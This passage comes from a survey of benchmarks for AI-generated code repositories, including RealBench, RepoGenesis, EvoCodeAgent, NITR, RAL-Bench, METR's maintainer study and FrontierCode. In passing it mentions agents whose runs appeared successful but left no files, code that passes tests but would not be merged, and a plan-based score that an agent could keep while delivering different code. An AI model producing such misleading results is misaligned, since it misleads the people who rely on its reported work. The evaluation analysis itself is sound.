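| DeepSeek-V3, all at once | 44.82% | 4.46% | 2.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, file by file | 49.35% | 21.20% | 14.62% |

An average Level 4 repository has about 96 components and 93 tests. In a repository of that size, GPT-4o's scores in the first row would mean that about 88 components existed but only 13 tests passed. The project would look nearly finished to someone who checked only the list of files and classes.

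When GPT-4o wrote file by file, its execution rate fell by 33 points and its test pass rate rose by two. With only ten repositories, a two-point rise is too small to mean much, but the drop in execution did not appear to reduce the pass rate. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 started with almost no code running, and both of its rates rose. A high execution rate is therefore weak evidence that tests will pass, although a very low one is a good sign that they will fail.

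In the smallest repositories, those at Level 1, writing file by file also raised completion and execution without raising the test pass rate. Averaged over all six models, completion rose from 66% to 96% and execution from 58% to 82%, while the test pass rate fell from 25% to 22%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every component in the Level 1 designs this way, and 70% of components ran, but its code passed only 5.6% of the tests.

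Completion also depends on how much of the design the model is given. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment without the class diagrams, leaving the models with the requirements and the package diagram. For repositories written all at once, average completion fell from 64% to 40%, and average execution from 37% to 23%. Part of the fall in completion is expected, because the model learns most method names from the class diagram. If the design calls a method `total` and the model calls it `sum_category`, the method counts as missing even if it does the same job. The completion rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model followed a detailed design, but a poor one for a benchmark that leaves the design to the model.

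### Percentages of what?

Execution was higher than completion in some of Li and colleagues' results, although they write that completion is always higher. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, reached 34.60% completion and 57.31% execution when it wrote the Level 1 repositories all at once. Without class diagrams, it reached 4.82% completion and 11.41% execution on Level 4. Completion could not be lower than execution if both were shares of the components in the design, since a component has to exist before it can run.

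Averaging can't make the execution rate higher than the completion rate, because if execution is no higher than completion in each repository, it is no higher in the average. Either the two rates have different denominators or one of the figures is wrong. Execution might be a share of the components that the model wrote, in which case 57% of the 35% ran, or roughly 20% of the design. It might also include components that were never in the design. In one RealBench example, a model left out the required function `directory_to_markdown` and wrote three that nobody had asked for. If those ran, they could raise the execution rate without affecting completion. A misprint is less likely for the Level 1 figures, because the averages printed below them were calculated from the same numbers.

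The denominator changes what the better-known results mean. GPT-4o's 81.45% execution rate on Level 4 could mean that about 81% of the design ran, or about 75% if the rate covers only what the model wrote. The gap between its completion and execution rates therefore may not equal the share of components that existed but crashed.

The paper's summary of execution gives 45.00% as the best average score, but Claude Sonnet 4's four file-by-file scores in the main table average 63.2%.

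The test pass rate is higher than the execution rate in five of the main table's 72 combinations of model, method and level. This can happen without a mistake, because the test pass rate counts tests and the execution rate counts components. Suppose only three of the ten components in `expenses` run, but 20 of its 38 tests check those three. If all 20 pass, the execution rate is 30% and the test pass rate is 53%. JavaBench avoids this by applying its checks in order to the same unit, so its pass score can never be higher than its compilation score.

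### How one bad import can fail every test

An import error can lower a test score even more than it lowers an execution rate. A test file usually begins by importing the code it checks. If that import fails, pytest can't load any of the tests in the file and, by default, doesn't run the tests in the other files either.

Suppose the 38 tests for `expenses` are in three files, with 16 for the ledger, 12 for the reader and 10 for the commands. The model has made one mistake, a misspelled import at the top of `reader.py`. The reader tests can't load, and the command tests can't either, because `main.py` imports `reader.py`. The 16 ledger tests load, but pytest stops before running them, so the project passes 0 of 38.

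NL2Repo-Bench sets pytest to continue when some tests fail to load, so the ledger tests would still run. If they all passed, the score would be 16 out of 38, or 42%. The evaluator has to keep the original 38 as the denominator, because dividing by the 16 tests that loaded would give a score of 100% even though the tool can't open a file.

Continuing past the error doesn't help if it is in a file that every test needs. Python runs a package's `__init__.py` before it loads anything else in the package, so a bad import there stops every test that uses the package. The score is again zero, even if correcting one word would make the whole suite pass.

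NL2Repo-Bench's choice seems better for partial credit, because a score of 42% distinguishes this project from one with no working code. If only full resolution counts, the choice makes no difference, because the project fails either way.

### Starting a service and installing a project

Other benchmarks check whether the software as a whole will start. In *RepoGenesis*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write microservices, small programs that respond to requests over a network. The evaluation set has 22 Python services and eight Java services. Each project must include a `start.sh` script that launches the service with a single command. The deployment success rate is the share of projects that start without a runtime error.

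Peng and colleagues also measure API coverage, which serves much the same purpose as RealBench's completion rate. An API endpoint is an address where other programs send a particular kind of request. A web version of `expenses` might have one endpoint for adding an entry and another for getting a total. The paper defines coverage as the share of required endpoints implemented with correct functionality. But the check only searches the source code for the address and the marker that declares an endpoint, so an endpoint with an empty function would count.

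The next table gives the Python results for four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The first three are commercial programming tools, and MetaGPT is an open-source system.

| Agent | API coverage | Deployment success | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 69.57% | 95.45% | 23.67% |
| Cursor | 73.91% | 68.18% | 22.15% |
| Antigravity | 60.00% | 13.64% | 19.17% |
| MetaGPT | 73.04% | 13.00% | 2.85% |

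MetaGPT declared about as many endpoints as Cursor, but its services seldom started. Copilot's services nearly always started, but most still failed. A service can start with a third of its endpoints missing, so deployment checks catch different faults from coverage checks. These include a missing or malformed `start.sh` and code written for an outdated version of a web framework. Deployment checks also caught runs of Cursor with another model, GPT-4.1, that appeared to succeed but left no files.

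Another puzzle is that Pass@1 is higher than deployment success in the Antigravity row. Peng and colleagues define Pass@1 as the share of repositories that pass every test, and the tests send requests to the running service, so a service that never starts should fail them. The two figures may come from different runs, or Pass@1 may include partial credit. Either way, subtracting one from the other would not give the share of services that started and then failed.

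E2E-SWE tests some of the same things across many kinds of software by doing a clean installation with the model's own `setup.sh`. Ding and colleagues also supply a similar script for each reference repository, which shows that the original project can be installed this way. The 13 models they tested in 2026 fully resolved between 11.7% and 67.7% of tasks. E2E-SWE does not score installation separately, so a task counts as unresolved whether `setup.sh` is broken or a single answer is wrong.

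This check can also miss an undeclared dependency. The fresh container already has the outside libraries, so `expenses` could pass every test even if its `pyproject.toml` left one out, and then fail for users who don't have that library.

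## Scoring conformance to a given design

A repository can contain every class and method in a design and still depart from it. The design for `expenses` has `reader.py` open the spreadsheet. A model might write all the named parts but have `Ledger` open the file and never use `reader.py`. The completion rate would be 100% and `expenses total food` could print the right answer. But if a programmer later changed `reader.py` to accept a new file format, the program still couldn't read it. Architecture conformance scores are meant to catch differences like this. Some researchers have people compare the given design with the repository's actual design, and others calculate how much of one appears in the other.

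### Human scores in RealBench

In RealBench, people score how well a generated project matches the benchmark's requirements (Requirement@1) and design (Architecture@1), each from 0 to 4. Li and colleagues first run DeepWiki, an AI tool that documents code repositories, on the project to produce a description of what the software does and a class diagram. A programmer with three years' experience checks both against the code and corrects them. A second person then compares the corrected versions with the benchmark's requirements and design and gives the scores.

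Requirement@1 can expose a project that runs well but does the wrong thing. One RealBench task required an auditor that checks the text and metadata stored in a database. The model wrote functions for creating and deleting collections of data but left out the auditing.

Li and colleagues added these scores partly because tests miss qualities such as performance and security. The procedure may not cover them either, because the scorer compares descriptions and diagrams. In one generated project, `squawk.py` ran an outside program in a way that would let an attacker insert commands. A feature summary or class diagram wouldn't normally show this flaw, so it could lower the score only if the first programmer noticed it and included it in the description.

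The two diagrams also come from different tools. Li and colleagues made the reference diagrams with Understand, a program that analyses source code, while DeepWiki draws the diagram of the generated project. Python allows functions outside classes, and the reference diagrams put these inside invented "service classes". If DeepWiki draws the same functions on their own, the diagrams will differ even where the code is identical, and the scorer must ignore that difference.

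A bigger problem is that readers cannot tell what the scores mean. Li and colleagues refer readers to a website for the scoring instructions but give no address, and the paper does not explain what separates a 2 from a 3. They also do not report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely two people's scores match for the same repository. Only one person gives each score, so the averages for the same code could differ depending on how strict the scorer is.

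Using one scorer is understandable, since six models wrote 61 repositories in three ways, with and without class diagrams, which makes 2,196 repositories with two scores each. But small differences should be ignored, such as the one between the average Architecture@1 of 1.57 at Level 2 and 1.55 at Level 4 when models wrote file by file. A gap like the one between GPT-4o's 3.48 and Qwen3-235B's 0.74, both at Level 2, is probably too large to be explained by the scorer's strictness.

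The scores seem to have detected at least one real structural fault. In the third method, the model wrote one file at a time and also saw the earlier files that the new one would import. Li and colleagues found that models often copied this earlier code into the new file, which breaks the design's division into modules. Architecture@1 averaged 1.64 with this method, compared with 1.88 when models wrote everything at once. The test pass rate was 13.7% in both cases, so it did not reflect the problem. The difference in Architecture@1 is small for a scale of unknown reliability, but it is in the expected direction.

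### Automatic matching

Automatic scores avoid the problem of inconsistent scorers, but they depend heavily on what the formula counts as a match. Zan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CodeS*, proposed an early one called SketchBLEU, which measures how similar a generated repository is to the reference. It is the average of four similarity measures with equal weight:

- the share of short runs of code symbols that also appear in the reference
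- the same share, with some symbols counting for more
- the overlap between two trees, each built from a repository's folders and the syntax of its files
- the overlap in how data moves between variables inside functions

SketchBLEU can be calculated without running the code. Zan and colleagues used it on 19 Python repositories, where one fine-tuned version of their system scored 63.31 out of 100, but that score doesn't show whether any of the software worked. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Realistic Project-Level Code Generation via Multi-Agent Collaboration and Semantic Architecture Modeling* that a project can score over 50 even if it fails to compile or run. They add that correct code may look very different from the reference, so a low score is not good evidence of failure either.

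Three of the same researchers later used a purely structural score. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *EVOCODEAGENT*, describe a system that first designs a repository, then writes a skeleton, and finally fills in the code. The design is a tree of files, classes and functions. A path runs from the top of the tree to the end of a branch, for example from `ledger.py` to `Ledger` to `total`. Architecture consistency measures how many paths the design shares with the reference repository:

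consistency = 2|Pn ∩ Pg| / (|Pn| + |Pg|)

Here |Pn| is the number of generated paths, |Pg| the number of reference paths, and |Pn ∩ Pg| the number that appear in both. The result is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no paths. The paper multiplies it by 100.

Suppose a larger version of `expenses` has 10 reference paths. An agent plans 8 paths, of which 6 are also in the reference. Its consistency is 2 × 6 / (8 + 10) = 12/18, or 0.67.

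Suppose 5 of the 6 shared paths are inside a folder called `core`, and the agent names that folder `accounts` instead. The path from `core/ledger.py` to `Ledger` to `total` now starts with `accounts/ledger.py`, so it no longer matches, and neither do the other four. Only one shared path is left, so consistency falls to 2 × 1 / 18, or 0.11. The program still behaves as before, as long as the imports use the new name.

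The penalty for a change depends on how high it is in the tree. Renaming `total` could break every other program that calls the method, but it loses only one path, compared with five for renaming the folder, which may affect nobody.

Paths also leave out most of the relationships in a class diagram, because they record only which file contains each class and which class contains each method. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) gives an example where this would matter. In its design for a paper-reviewing system, each `User` holds a list of roles, so the same person can be an author and a reviewer. A model instead made `Author` and `Reviewer` subclasses of `User`, which limits each person to one role. If the files, classes and methods kept their names, the path score would not change, though someone comparing the two class diagrams should notice the difference at once.

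The most serious weakness of the score in EvoCodeAgent is that Zhao and colleagues take the generated paths from the plan at the end of the design phase rather than from the delivered code. An agent could plan a perfect match, write something else and keep its score. The researchers parse the reference code to get its paths, and could have parsed the finished projects the same way. That would also have let them score CodeS and MetaGPT, two other systems in the comparison, which they left unscored because neither produces an explicit structure.

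The plan isn't much of a test of design ability either, because the agent receives UML diagrams and a document with the reference repository's directory tree and a summary of each file's classes and functions. A high consistency score mainly shows that the agent copied that design into its plan.

### Does a closer match mean more working code?

The EvoCodeAgent results allow a rough check of whether conformance tracks correctness. If it does, a team could check the design first and expect the code to pass its tests. Zhao and colleagues removed one component of the system at a time and ran each version on CodeProjectEval, a set of 18 Python projects that average about 2,400 lines. The last row of the table is ProjectGen, the group's 2025 system. All the versions used GPT-5.

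| Version | Architecture consistency | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCodeAgent, complete | 86.04 | 27.73% |
| Without stored experience | 85.90 | 17.23% |
| Without updates to the design during coding | 82.28 | 21.08% |
| Without tools | 81.44 | 10.88% |
| ProjectGen | 55.78 | 18.07% |

Stored experience consists of general lessons the system draws from its earlier repairs, such as keeping optional parameters optional. Without it, the system's test pass rate fell by more than ten points, while consistency fell by only 0.14.

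This is weaker evidence than it seems that conformance and correctness are separate. EvoCodeAgent uses its stored experience only while writing code, after the plan that determines the consistency score is finished, so removing the experience could hardly have changed the score except by chance. The result shows that a score based on the plan can't detect mistakes made after planning, but it leaves open whether the finished code matched the design in either version.

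The third row suggests how large chance differences might be. Design updates during coding also happen after the planning phase, yet consistency was 3.8 points lower without them. If that drop is noise, the 4.6-point drop without tools may be mostly noise too, although the system does use its tools during planning.

Comparing the last two rows, which used the same model and projects, gives better evidence. Without tools, EvoCodeAgent's plans matched the reference far more closely than ProjectGen's (81 against 56), but its code passed fewer tests (11% against 18%). A much closer match between plan and reference therefore did not guarantee better software.

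The complete EvoCodeAgent beat ProjectGen on both scores with each of two models on each of two benchmarks, but the gains in the two scores were not proportional. On DevBench's ten small Python projects, with GPT-5, consistency rose from 62 to 85, while the number of tests passed rose from 71 to 75 out of 124. With DeepSeek-V3.2, EvoCodeAgent's median consistency on those projects was 100, so its plan matched the reference exactly in at least six of the ten, but it still failed about half of the tests.

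The two columns also weight the projects differently, because consistency is an average over projects, while the test figure is an overall rate for the benchmark. Flask, a web framework, has 482 of CodeProjectEval's 3,348 tests, so it counts for about 14% of the test result and less than 6% of the consistency score. A large change in one project could therefore change one column and barely affect the other.

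Coding systems that start from the same design can produce code with very different pass rates. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Code and EvoCodeAgent the same documents, including a complete design, for a library called `deprecated`, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model for both. Claude Code passed 11.2% of the tests when it checked its own work, and 18.8% when it received results from a separate set of tests after each round. EvoCodeAgent, which also received such results, passed 51.4%. One library is not enough to rank the systems.

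RealBench's human scores also show that architecture conformance and test pass rates can diverge. GPT-4o received the highest Architecture@1 in the main results, 3.48, for Level 2 repositories written all at once. Those repositories passed 5.39% of their tests, the lowest rate of the six models at that level. They also scored only 1.42 on Requirement@1, so the scorers judged the structure mostly right and the function mostly wrong. At Level 4, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest test pass rate, 14.30%, but tied for the lowest Architecture@1, 0.60.

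The test pass rate and Architecture@1 are somewhat related when averaged over all six models. For repositories written all at once, both were highest at Level 1, followed by Levels 3, 2 and 4. Some groups of repositories were probably harder in every respect. But within a level, how closely a model followed the design was a poor guide to how well its code worked.

### What the class diagrams contributed

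Li and colleagues also tested whether having a detailed design helps a model write working software. They removed the class diagrams and kept the requirements and the package diagram. Completion and execution fell, as the previous section described, and so did every other measure. The table averages the results over the six models and the four levels.

| Score | All at once, with class diagrams | All at once, without | File by file, with class diagrams | File by file, without |
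|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 37.4% | 23.0% | 51.6% | 16.5% |
| Test pass rate | 13.7% | 6.3% | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| Requirement@1 | 1.77 | 0.98 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Architecture@1 | 1.88 | 1.03 | 1.95 | 0.69 |

The paper's text gives the lowest test pass rate as 3.60%, but its results for the four levels average 4.1%. By either figure, test passes fell by about three-quarters when models wrote file by file.

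Li and colleagues conclude that detailed design is very important for generating repositories. But a class diagram contains the exact names that the tests call, as well as showing how the parts fit together and describing each class and method in a sentence or so. Without the names, even a correct method can fail every test written for it. The package diagram lists what each package makes available to the others, so the models still had some of the names, but far from all.

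Architecture@1 was also bound to fall without the class diagrams, because the scorers were comparing the models' work with a design the models were not given.

The fall in Requirement@1, by almost half, is more interesting because this score depends on what the software does, so a different method name shouldn't affect it. The written requirements were the same in both conditions, so if the scoring is at all reliable, the class diagrams must have given the models some information about what to build. That information more likely came from the descriptions of individual methods than from the arrangement of the classes, and a plain list of those descriptions might have helped just as much.

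DesBench, a set of 30 small Java projects from He and colleagues, comes closer to separating these effects. Models received the requirements alone or with one of four additions: a list of method names, a class diagram, a code skeleton with the bodies of the main methods removed, or both the skeleton and the diagram. The seven models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and the table shows the results for the strongest, DeepSeek-R1.

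| Added to the requirements | Reference method names found in the code | Compiled | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 84% | 0% |
| Method names | 91% | 88% | 0% |
| Class diagram | 88% | 86% | 3% |
| Code skeleton | 99% | 100% | 54% |
| Class diagram and skeleton | 99% | 99% | 50% |

He and colleagues attribute the low scores without a skeleton mainly to missing or mismatched classes and methods that the tests call. In one project, the design specified a method named `calculateTotalPrice()`, but the model named it `calculateTotalArtworkPrice()`. In another, the method had the right name but accepted a `LocalDateTime` instead of the specified `Date`. Either mistake is enough to fail a project under full resolution, even if the calculation is correct.

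The 0% in the first row is therefore almost no evidence about whether DeepSeek-R1 could design working software. The model's input didn't specify what the tests would call. The list of method names alone didn't help, because a test also needs the right class and parameters.

He and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty following high-level designs. This is fair for the class diagram, which specified the names and types that the models changed. But the skeleton specifies nearly everything the tests rely on and includes some finished code, such as simple methods that read or set a value, so the jump from 3% to 54% does not show that a skeleton is a better description of a design. Adding the class diagram to the skeleton made no clear difference for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the other models passed slightly more projects with both, and some slightly fewer.

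Acceptance tests that only run commands would better measure the value of a design, because they don't depend on method names. If pass rates on these tests still fell when the class diagrams were removed, missing method names could not explain the drop.

### One design among many

The main objection to conformance scores is that the reference design usually records just one way of building the software. RealBench and CodeProjectEval both take their designs from finished repositories. For CodeProjectEval, Zhao and colleagues produced the UML diagrams with the analysis tool Pyreverse and the directory tree with a standard Linux command. Such designs include whatever helper functions and compromises the original developers left in the code, and nobody weighed the designs against alternatives. Another team could meet the same requirements with different classes, and its low score would not show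 whether its design was worse or only different.

Designs written before the code reduce part of this problem. He et al. drew up the DesBench designs first, then wrote Java projects to fit them. They also asked models to produce class diagrams from the requirements and matched the parts by hand to those in their own designs, accepting synonyms. They scored the match with the same kind of formula as path consistency. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.85 for classes but only 0.56 for operations, the methods that carry out the requirements. Its diagrams largely matched the researchers' on which classes the system needed, but much less on which class should do what.

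Some of the differences were plainly faults. One diagram had separate `Dog` and `Cat` classes and also a field for the type of pet, which stores the same fact twice. A reviewer could object to that without seeing a reference design. Other differences are debatable. He and colleagues criticise a model for leaving out an `Enrollment` class between `Course` and `Student`, although the system description never mentions one. They consider the class crucial because it can hold details such as course scores, but a system that doesn't need to store those details could do without it.

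Conformance is worth scoring because a team may require exactly the design it specified. Li and colleagues built RealBench around waterfall development, where programmers receive a finished design and write code to match. If someone else is already writing a web page that calls `Ledger.total`, an equally elegant project without a `Ledger` class is useless to them. This holds even if the design came from existing code, as long as the model received it before starting work.

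This argument is a good defence of RealBench's main experiment, where the models had the class diagrams, but not of the experiment without them. It also would not justify scoring E2E-SWE or ProgramBench submissions against the original project's structure, since those benchmarks let the agent choose the structure.

Even a team with a fixed design is unlikely to care equally about every part of it. The name of a public method matters because other code calls it, while the name of a private helper function usually matters less. The path score counts each as one path. A specification can avoid this equal weighting by stating which parts are fixed, as Zero2Repo's Interface Contract does for the functions that users call. A team can also fix parts of the internal structure, for example with a rule that `ledger.py` must never import `main.py`, and check the delivered code for violations without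 comparing the rest of the repository with a reference.

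## Checking structure and quality that tests do not see

Programmers were checking code against its design long before language models wrote any of it. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, compared the dependencies an engineer expects with those in the source code. The engineer sketches the modules and draws an arrow wherever one should use another. A tool extracts the actual calls or imports from the code, and a short map assigns files to modules. If D is the set of arrows in the design and C the set in the code, each arrow belongs to one of three groups:

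- convergences, D ∩ C, which are in both
- divergences, C \ D, which are only in the code
- absences, D \ C, which are only in the design

### Three modules and a rule

In the design for `expenses`, `main.py` uses `reader.py` and `ledger.py`, and `reader.py` uses `ledger.py`. Suppose a model gives `Ledger` a method that loads a spreadsheet by calling `reader.py`, and `main.py` uses this method instead of calling `reader.py` directly.

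| Dependency | In the design | In the code | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` → `ledger` | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| `reader` → `ledger` | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| `main` → `reader` | Yes | No | Absence |
| `ledger` → `reader` | No | Yes | Divergence |

If the new import is inside the method, Python loads both files without error, the tool prints the right totals, and tests of its commands would pass. But the two modules now depend on each other, so a programmer who wants to reuse `Ledger` in another project has to include the spreadsheet code too.

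The map makes this comparison less strict than path matching, where renaming one folder can greatly lower the score. If a folder is renamed here, the engineer changes a line of the map and the arrows match again.

In the main example from Murphy and colleagues, a developer compared his idea of a Unix memory system with NetBSD, an operating system of about 250,000 lines of C. A seven-line map covered the parts he cared about, and the tool computed and displayed the comparison in 20 seconds. One divergence was a set of calls from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk. He concluded that these calls were part of an optimisation, so a divergence may be a sensible decision that the design left out. But in a compiler that students found hard to change, almost all pairs of modules had divergences between them, which partly explained the difficulty.

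Once a team has decided that a dependency is unacceptable, it can write a test for it. ArchUnit, a library for Java, lets programmers express such rules in code. In a Java version of `expenses`, this rule would forbid the divergence in the table:

```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..ledger..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..reader..")
```

The rule runs alongside the ordinary tests and fails if any class in the ledger package uses one in the reader package. Similar rules can stop a lower layer from calling a higher one, or reject circular dependencies. A check for circular dependencies would have found RealBench's circular import without running the code.

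These rules cannot show whether the work is divided sensibly. A model that puts all of `expenses` in one file, as models tended to do in ProgramBench, breaks no rule about imports between modules because the program has no such imports. A reflexion model would report three absences, though. Neither method would detect a problem if `reader.py` calculated all the totals and `ledger.py` only stored a list, as long as the arrows stayed the same. Import rules also miss dependencies that involve no import, such as when two modules must use the same layout for a temporary file.

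### NITR

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NITR, a benchmark built around structural checks. Models change small existing C++ projects instead of writing new ones. Each of the 21 cases has a maintainable solution and a plausible shortcut. Hidden functional tests check the behaviour, and a script written for each case checks the structure.

In one case, the project already has code that parses and validates filters, and the request is to accept filters typed as `status=open, priority=3`. A maintainable solution converts the text into the project's existing filter format and passes it to the existing code. The shortcut is to write a second parser, which programmers would have to keep consistent with the original. The script searches for signs of a second parser, such as functions that convert text to numbers, or repeated field names and error messages. The request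 doesn't mention any of this, and no model passed the case.

Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a model that either replied directly or worked as an agent. Each configuration tried each case once, for 483 attempts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests and the structural check | 175 | 36.2% |
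| Passed the functional tests, failed the structural check | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed only the functional tests | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not build | 42 | 8.7% |

Zhu and colleagues call 64 attempts "behaviorally correct yet structurally wrong". These make up 13.3% of all attempts, including those that never compiled, and 27% of the 239 attempts that passed the functional tests. The second figure is more useful for deciding how far to trust passing code. One of the paper's tables lists only 32 such outcomes, which must be an error, since the text reports 48 in three cases alone.

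NITR's overall pass rate also reflects more than maintainability. It would have been 49.5% with functional tests alone, so the structural checks lowered it by about 13 points. Most of the other failures came from ordinary bugs and build errors, which were probably more common because agents could read the project but not run anything.

The pass rates by dimension (the aspect of maintainability that a case mainly tests) also require both checks to pass.

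| Dimension | Configurations that passed each case, of 23 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership and lifecycle | 23, 4 | 58.7% |
| Change locality | 18, 10, 5 | 47.8% |
| Side-effect isolation | 21, 1 | 47.8% |
| Testability and determinism | 21, 8, 2 | 44.9% |
| Extension structure | 19, 0 | 41.3% |
| Reuse of existing code | 22, 0, 0 | 31.9% |
| Interfaces and substitutability | 10, 2 | 26.1% |
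| Separation of responsibilities | 7, 0 | 15.2% |
| Dependency control | 2, 0 | 4.3% |

The gaps between cases within a dimension are often as large as the gap between dependency control and state ownership that Zhu and colleagues emphasise. All but one configuration passed one of the reuse cases, and none passed the other two. Each dimension has only two or three cases, so its average mostly reflects which cases the researchers wrote. The number of changes in a case seems to matter more than its dimension. Configurations passed 53.5% of attempts at cases with a single change, but only 20.6% of attempts at cases where they had to build on their own earlier changes.

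The best configurations, agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each passed 12 of the 21 cases. Both models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do considerably better.

### When a structural check rejects good code

Seventeen of the 64 structural failures come from one debatable case. The task is to extend an `add` function, in three steps, from whole numbers to three more numeric types. The 17 failing configurations wrote a separate one-line version for each type. The check required a single template (a C++ function that works for many types) so that the next type would need no new code.

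That preference is reasonable, but the separate versions are hardly bad code. They accept only the four requested types, while the paper's plain template would also accept two pieces of text and join them. A team might want the stricter behaviour. The general finding holds without this case, but the arguable rule has a noticeable effect. Excluding the case lowers the share of attempts that failed the structural check, among those that passed the functional tests, from 27% to 22%.

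Checks that search for names in the code can also reject sound solutions. In a case about giving a sorting stage a narrower view of its data, the script looks for type names such as `SortView` or `IHitSorting`. Zhu and colleagues say this is not a style preference, because the project already follows a naming pattern, but a model could still create the right kind of type and fail because it chose an unexpected name. They reduced this risk by testing each script on maintainable solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but people who design a check may not think of every sound alternative.

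Hidden structural rules are easiest to defend when the existing project makes them clear. For example, a programmer who finds a working filter parser should know not to write another. An empty folder has no such evidence, so the specification for a new repository should state any structural rule that affects the score.

### General measures of quality

Some measures of quality don't require a particular structure. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAL-Bench, which applies five such measures to whole repositories. For each of 38 Python projects, the model gets a short requirement and a list of the expected modules and packages, and writes the repository in one reply. Functional tests give one score, and a weighted sum of the following measures gives a separate non-functional score.

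| Quality | What is measured | How it becomes a score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | The Maintainability Index, a formula based on code size and complexity | r / (1 + r), where r is the generated project's index divided by the reference's | 0.36 |
| Security | High-risk warnings from a code scanner | (reference warnings + 1) / (generated warnings + 1), at most 1 | 0.24 |
| Robustness | Tests with invalid, extreme or unexpected inputs | Share passed | 0.16 |
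| Efficiency | Running time | Reference time / generated time, at most 1 | 0.12 |
| Resource use | Memory and processor use | Average of two similar ratios | 0.12 |

Under the maintainability formula, a project that matches the reference has r = 1 and scores 0.5, and one with half the reference's index scores 0.33. So the 11 standard models' average of 33% does not mean their code was a third as maintainable as the reference code. A perfect copy of the reference would get a non-functional score of only 0.82.

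The 16 models, released between 2023 and 2025, scored higher on non-functional quality than on function. The standard models averaged 52% and 34%, and the five "thinking" models, which reason before replying, averaged 50% and 30%. The two scores are only loosely related. Their correlation across all 16 models is 0.62, but it falls to 0.36 without DeepSeek-R1, which came last on both. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed about 27.5% of the functional tests, but their non-functional scores were 58% and 35%.

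Part of the relationship comes from the scoring. Efficiency and resource use score zero if their tests fail, so broken code gets no points for speed even if it is fast. Pan and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.2 to plan first left its functional score almost unchanged but cut its efficiency score from 43% to 14%. The planned code may have been slower, or it may have failed the efficiency tests more often.

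By contrast, the security and maintainability scores may be too high, because a project that leaves out half its features has less code to trigger warnings. GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for the best security score, 97%, while passing 30% of the functional tests. GPT-4o had the best maintainability score but passed fewer functional tests than average. The scores are more useful for comparing projects that work about equally well. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the Maintainability Index doesn't measure naming or architectural clarity, so it would not reflect the circular dependency in `expenses`.

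### What maintainers reject

Maintainers can judge aspects of code quality that are hard to put into a formula. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and 265 of the patches had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave their main reason.

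The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

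Reviewers rejected some of these patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. Human review therefore finds wrong behaviour that the tests miss, as well as quality problems.

The comparison with human patches favours people in one respect, since developers had usually revised their patches after feedback, while the agents had a single attempt. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code. The study is good evidence that code can pass tests without being ready to merge. The size of the gap may not apply to current models or to whole repositories, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average.

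### Turning reviews into a benchmark

For the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote down their standards in advance. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, and the first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects.

Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge code that failed them. Code that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the code meets. Tests check behaviour, while a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another check limits which files the agent may change and how much. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, because a test that passes there does not detect the problem.

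One task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. That decision is easier to defend than NITR's rule about `add`, because the task was to send every warning through the function.

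Lu and colleagues also try to avoid rejecting valid solutions that differ from the reference. Each task's writer has to produce one such solution, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose. This helps with mismatched names, but it makes part of the grading depend on another model's judgement.

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks and stricter criteria. Some results follow, each at the model's best reasoning setting.

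| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

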